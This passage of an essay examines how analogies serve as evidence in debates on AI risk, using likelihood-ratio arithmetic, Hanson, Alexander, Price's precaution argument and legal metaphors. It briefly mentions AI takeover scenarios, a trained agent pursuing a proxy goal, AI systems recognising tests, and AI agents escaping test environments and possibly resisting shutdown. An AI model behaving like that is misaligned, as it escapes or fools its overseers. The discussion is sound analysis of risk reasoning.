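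Barnett would accept an analogy as evidence if it came from a systematic search. Someone would have to collect every relevant case, including the ones that evoke the wrong image, and work out how often each outcome occurred.

### What a ban would cost

Several readers defended analogies against a ban, although Barnett hadn't asked for one. People who have to justify a form of argument every time they use it will tend to stop using it, even where it would have helped. And since nobody can observe superhuman AI, everyone has to compare it to something they know. Barnett did so himself when he wrote that he expects AIs to be "born directly into our society". A reader pointed out that this makes AI sound like a child, and that constant contact with people is more reassuring in a child than in an alien. Barnett had labelled the passage as a picture and not an argument, but the exchange shows that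 word choice can imply a comparison, which is harder to check than an open analogy.

Another reader agreed that analogies are weak evidence and suggested ranking them below reference classes and models of how AI works. On this view, a single good model should override any number of analogies. The reader added that a reference class is only as good as the agreement to use it, because when each side keeps proposing its own, they are just exchanging analogies.

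A more practical suggestion was to pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain which is closer to AI. Cotra and Wiblin had partly done this by discussing the view that AI is a tool like Google Maps, but Barnett objected that few informed optimists think of AI that way. Pairing works only if an opponent would choose the rival analogy. The chimpanzee and the retriever differ in two ways that matter here, and adding a third animal lets us consider each difference separately.

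| | Did people shape its temperament? | Does it become more powerful than its keeper? |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | no | yes |
| Golden retriever | yes, by breeding | no |
| Horse | yes, by breeding | yes, in strength |
| Advanced AI | yes, by training, though imperfectly | yes, if the argument's assumption is right |

A horse could kill its rider but rarely does, so it is a better analogy for an optimist to use than the dog. But a horse is stronger than people without being smarter, and riders control it partly by outthinking it. No familiar animal is smarter than people and also has a temperament that people shaped. Animal comparisons therefore provide little evidence about that combination, which is what the two sides disagree about.

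Barnett has also found that on forums where many people worry about AI, comparing it to domesticated animals draws more objections than comparing it to aliens. One reader explained this by saying that people have limited time and spend it criticizing bad arguments for conclusions they reject. If so, an analogy may go unchallenged in a like-minded group because nobody there has looked for its flaws.

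### Testing the general claim

Robin Hanson makes a similar complaint in *Vet Abstractions*, a post on Overcoming Bias. An abstraction drops detail, which lets people apply what they know about one case to another by analogy, but the reliability of the result depends on the context. Hanson thinks educated people trust abstractions too much because they gain much more status from using them fluently than from noticing when they fail. Academics at least challenge and test one another's abstractions, but new ones spread with less testing in informal groups of clever people. He says this is his main criticism of discussions about AI risk.

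One of his remedies is to collect examples and see whether the abstract claim holds for them. The evolution analogy depends on the abstract claim that a process which selects strongly for one result produces minds that want something else. Humans are one example, and dairy cows are another, since farmers have bred them to produce milk but they want grass and company. Those wants have never stopped anyone from milking them, so the general claim can be true and the mismatch still harmless.

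Hanson also recommends listening to people who, like him, have learned the tests used in many fields. A commenter replied that respected polymaths ran medicine before the twentieth century and got most of it wrong. The commenter thought medicine improved only when it became more closely connected to experimental data.

### One fit in fifty

Some arithmetic shows how much selection matters. Suppose that a comparison picked at random has a 20% chance of fitting a claim about AI if the claim is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. A random comparison that fits then has a likelihood ratio of 2. But an advocate doesn't pick at random. She looks through *n* comparisons and presents one that fits, so the ratio for what her listener hears is

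(1 − 0.8ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

| Comparisons searched | Chance of finding a fit if the claim is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 1.4 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 1.005 |

Fifty is a realistic number, since Maas found 55 analogies for AI. An advocate who can choose from so many will nearly always find one that fits, so her success gives the listener almost no information. The listener would learn much more from the number that fit. If a neutral person checked all 50 and reported that ten did, the likelihood ratio would be

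(0.2/0.1)¹⁰ × (0.8/0.9)⁴⁰ ≈ 9.

If only five fitted, the ratio would be about 1/6, which is evidence against the claim. An advocate who presents one good example leaves out how many fitted.

A single comparison can still provide evidence by leading to a fact about AI that would be less likely if the claim were false. People's taste for sugar suggested that a trained system might learn to pursue something that merely accompanied its reward. Langosco's team found an agent that did this when it ran past the coin. The strength of the evidence then depends on the experiment. Once a listener knows the result, the sugar analogy adds very little, and the same is often true of other good analogies.

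### Counting one premise three times

Speakers often give several analogies in a row, and a listener may treat each one as a separate reason. Suppose she starts with a credence of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and each of three analogies has a likelihood ratio of 2. If they are independent, her new odds are

1/19 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/19,

which is a credence of about 30%. But if all three rest on the same premise, she should count it only once:

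1/19 × 2 = 2/19,

or about 9.5%. Someone who multiplies anyway ends up about three times as confident as she should be.

The likelihood ratio for each new analogy depends on what the listener has already heard. Once she has taken the premise into account, hearing it again with different animals is no more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so the second and third ratios are 1. In practice, analogies usually overlap only partly. If the second and third each had a ratio of 1.2, her credence would be about 13%.

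A reader can find a shared premise by asking whether a single objection would weaken all the analogies at once. The comparisons with gorillas, superior aliens and a grown tiger would all be much weaker if AI systems turned out to have no aims of their own. Sceptics can also mistake analogies that share a premise for independent evidence. Their comparisons with safe jet engines and the long use of aspirin both depend on people surviving the early failures and learning from them. The same mistake affects how we count experts. If five researchers began to worry after hearing the same lecture, their agreement is little better evidence than the lecture was.

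Analogies sometimes support different steps of one argument, and each should then change only the probability of its own step. Suppose catastrophe requires that training gives an AI harmful aims (20%) and that such an AI would take control (25%), for a total of 5%. The evolution analogy bears on the first step and the gorilla analogy on the second. If each has a likelihood ratio of 2, the probabilities rise to 33% and 40%, and the total to about 13%. Treating both as direct evidence of catastrophe would give 17%.

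### Persuasion that favours the truth

Scott Alexander compares methods of persuasion by asking whether they help people who are right more than people who are wrong. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex), he calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because in good conditions people who are right can present stronger evidence. Violence and rhetoric are symmetric weapons, which work equally well for anyone. Documentaries are also symmetric. A health institute can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company paid for. If both have good film-makers, Alexander expects both films to be convincing whatever the facts are. He writes that people who win this way win by coincidence. He would still use symmetric weapons, since the other side will, but wouldn't rely on them in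 the long run.

Whether an analogy persuades people of true claims more often than false ones depends mostly on what they do with it. Suppose a vivid comparison persuades 60% of an audience whether the claim is true or false. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence for the claim. Now suppose they check whether the connection in the familiar case also holds for AI, and as a result 50% accept the claim if it is true and 20% if it is false. Fewer people are persuaded, but the ratio is now 2.5, so their agreement is some evidence that the claim is true.

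Alexander's conditions for a productive debate are demanding. Two people must talk directly to each other, respect each other and both hope to learn something, with a fixed subject and no audience cheering for points. The Munk Debate had a large audience and a winner. The eight weeks of discussion between sceptics and concerned experts came much closer to these conditions and still changed little, though Alexander expects change to be slow even when a debate goes well. In his example, two research teams disagreed about whether correcting people's false beliefs strengthens those beliefs. The teams ran a larger study together and found that it generally doesn't. They had the advantage that an experiment could settle their question.

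He later qualified his faith in reason. In Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), he argues that on some questions the arguments that are easy to understand mostly favour the wrong side. People who study such a question a little may move further from the truth, and would need to study it much more to get back. For example, he thinks a large pay rise for members of Congress would be worthwhile, because it would cost each American about $2 and might attract slightly better people to make decisions worth trillions. But he expects he would quickly lose that argument on social media to anyone who mentioned poor single mothers.

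It isn't obvious which side of the AI debate has the arguments that are easier to make. LeCun's joke about the ballpoint pen and the remark about chimpanzees both take seconds to say and much longer to answer. In a short exchange, an audience is likely to prefer the comparison that needs the least explanation, which has little to do with which comparison is right.

### Analogies the speaker doesn't rely on

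Hinton's stated reasons for fearing AI are about weight sharing and sub-goals, so his fear presumably doesn't come from anything he knows about tigers. A speaker in his position may wonder whether it is honest to persuade people with a comparison that didn't persuade him.

Similarly, physics teachers often compare electric current to water in a pipe, but their evidence for what they say about current comes from experiments. The comparison preserves the relation they want to explain, that more pressure produces more flow. They drop it where it fails, since a cut wire doesn't leak current the way a cut pipe leaks water.

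A listener may mistake an analogy for the speaker's evidence and become more confident for a reason that the speaker himself gives no weight. He can avoid this by saying that the analogy is only an illustration and then giving his actual reason. If he isn't sure whether the analogy is an illustration or evidence, he can ask himself whether he would become less confident if it failed.

Speakers also can't control what an analogy brings to a listener's mind. One of Barnett's readers liked the comparison with aliens because it suggests only that nobody knows what will happen. Barnett replied that the word "alien" makes him think of a Hollywood species bent on extermination.

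Some of Barnett's readers thought that giving up analogies would fail, because most people need something concrete. One doubted that anyone could write a short, vivid explanation of AI risk for the public without them, and Barnett didn't offer an example. But in the experiments on metaphor, metaphors made messages only slightly more persuasive on average, so a speaker who labels his analogy as an illustration probably loses little persuasive force. He could also use several dissimilar analogies to show that his argument doesn't depend on any of them, though a listener might then count each one as a separate reason.

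### A low bar for attention

Someone who admits that her analogies are weak evidence may reply that weak evidence is enough when the danger is so great. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, defends the principle behind this reply, which is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

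Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that institutions set their standards of proof by how bad each kind of error would be. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having because missing a real one is worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. The day before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle flights ended in the loss of the shuttle.

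For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude standard. It has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he treats this as an upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might end the species. The comparison is loose, because a flight lasts a few hours and most forecasts about AI cover decades. A simple calculation makes the point better. A precaution is worth its cost if

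*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*),

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *C* the cost of the precaution, *r* the share of the risk it removes and *L* the loss. Suppose we value eight billion lives at $100,000 each, far less than most governments would, so that the loss is $800 trillion. A research programme that costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is then worthwhile if the probability is above 1 in 80,000. The sceptics in the eight-week debate gave a median of 0.12%, which is almost a hundred times higher.

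By the same calculation, a policy that removed a tenth of the risk but cost $10 trillion would be worth it only if the probability were above 12.5%. A grave danger is therefore a reason to pay for cheap precautions and more research, but not for every measure proposed to reduce it. Some measures could also create dangers of their own, which the calculation should include.

The size of the loss doesn't make the disaster more probable either. A listener can support the research programme and still put the probability of disaster at 0.12%. Price argues that the burden of proof falls on people who want to set the risk aside, which is reasonable when deciding which risks deserve attention. But a burden of proof is a rule for acting under uncertainty, and it doesn't show how probable the disaster is, just as a court can acquit someone without finding that he is probably innocent. Price takes no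 position on how large the risk is.

Critics object that the principle would forbid almost anything, since anyone can invent a disaster large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Price grants that this worry is fair in general, but says it doesn't apply here because the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance and posts as bgarfinkel, complicates this answer by noting that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. For several of these risks, he thinks it reasonable to start with about a 10% credence that they will lead to disaster by default. If nobody can analyse such a risk well enough to revise the number, it may stay there. The 10% would then reflect ignorance as much as danger, so it would be a good reason to investigate the risk but wouldn't justify much confidence about it.

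### When a metaphor becomes law

Analogies can have large effects on policy even if they hardly change anyone's beliefs. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI cites the first crime experiment as evidence that metaphors influence policy, but later experiments found much smaller effects. Even so, in court cases such as the copyright suits over image generators, an analogy may need to persuade only one judge.

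In the United States, for example, Section 230 of a 1996 law protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a chatbot is like a search engine, the company that runs it may have some of this protection when the chatbot makes a false statement about someone. If it is more like an author, the company may have to pay damages. The Supreme Court could have clarified how far the law extends in two 2023 cases but did not. Lawyers have also compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences under international law.

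Metaphors can also influence which institutions governments build. The American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land or sea, and Maas thinks this supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command. People who compare AI to nuclear technology often propose an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors track uranium and plutonium. Those materials are scarce and hard to hide, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Inspectors might do better to track the chips that run the models.

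An analogy that fits a technology when lawmakers write a rule may not fit it later. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits countries from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send a warhead part of the way round the Earth, which technically didn't count as putting it in orbit. Maas therefore cares more about how policymakers choose a metaphor for AI than about finding the right one. He wants them to ask which features a metaphor hides, what other metaphors they could have used, and what each would imply for regulation.

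### A procedure for the listener

A listener who hears a new analogy about AI can test it in a few minutes:

1. Write down the claim that the analogy supports and your credence in it before you heard the analogy.
2. Work out what caused the outcome in the familiar case.
3. Look for a difference in AI that would stop the same cause from working.
4. Find a similar case that an opponent would choose, and ask why it turned out differently.
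5. Check whether you have already counted another analogy that depends on the same premise.
6. Change your credence by an amount you could defend, and name an observation that would change it more.

In 1935, scientists in Queensland released cane toads to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned many native animals that ate them. Nobody has found a way to get rid of the toads. A speaker might warn that releasing a powerful AI system would be similar.

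Suppose the listener thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI system will spread beyond its developers' control this century and that people will be unable to remove it. The toads became permanent because they could feed themselves and bred faster than people could kill them. They didn't need to be clever, so this analogy doesn't depend on the same premise as the one about gorillas, and she can count it as separate evidence. An AI system that could copy itself might spread much faster than toads. But the toads found food and water wherever they went, while a large model needs expensive computers that people own and can switch off, so the toads' persistence might well not be evidence that an AI system would persist.

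An opponent would instead cite a South American moth that Australian scientists began releasing in 1926. Its caterpillars eat prickly pear, a cactus that had overrun millions of hectares of farmland. They destroyed most of the cactus, and the moth didn't become a pest in Australia. Scientists had first tested whether the caterpillars would eat other plants, but they made no comparable study of what the toads would do to wildlife. The contrast supports testing AI systems before release, although some of them, unlike caterpillars, can recognise a test. Many introduced species also fail to survive. In a 2016 study, Matthew Cock and colleagues counted 6,158 releases of insects to control other insects, and only about a third led to a lasting population.

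The listener might reasonably settle on a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which would raise her credence from 5% to about 5.5%. The AI agents that escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026 are like toads that have got out of a tank, since the escape alone doesn't show that they could survive outside. Her credence should rise much further if AI systems proved able to obtain their own computing power and keep running while people tried to shut them down. Whether they can do this is almost the same question as the forecasters' best crux.
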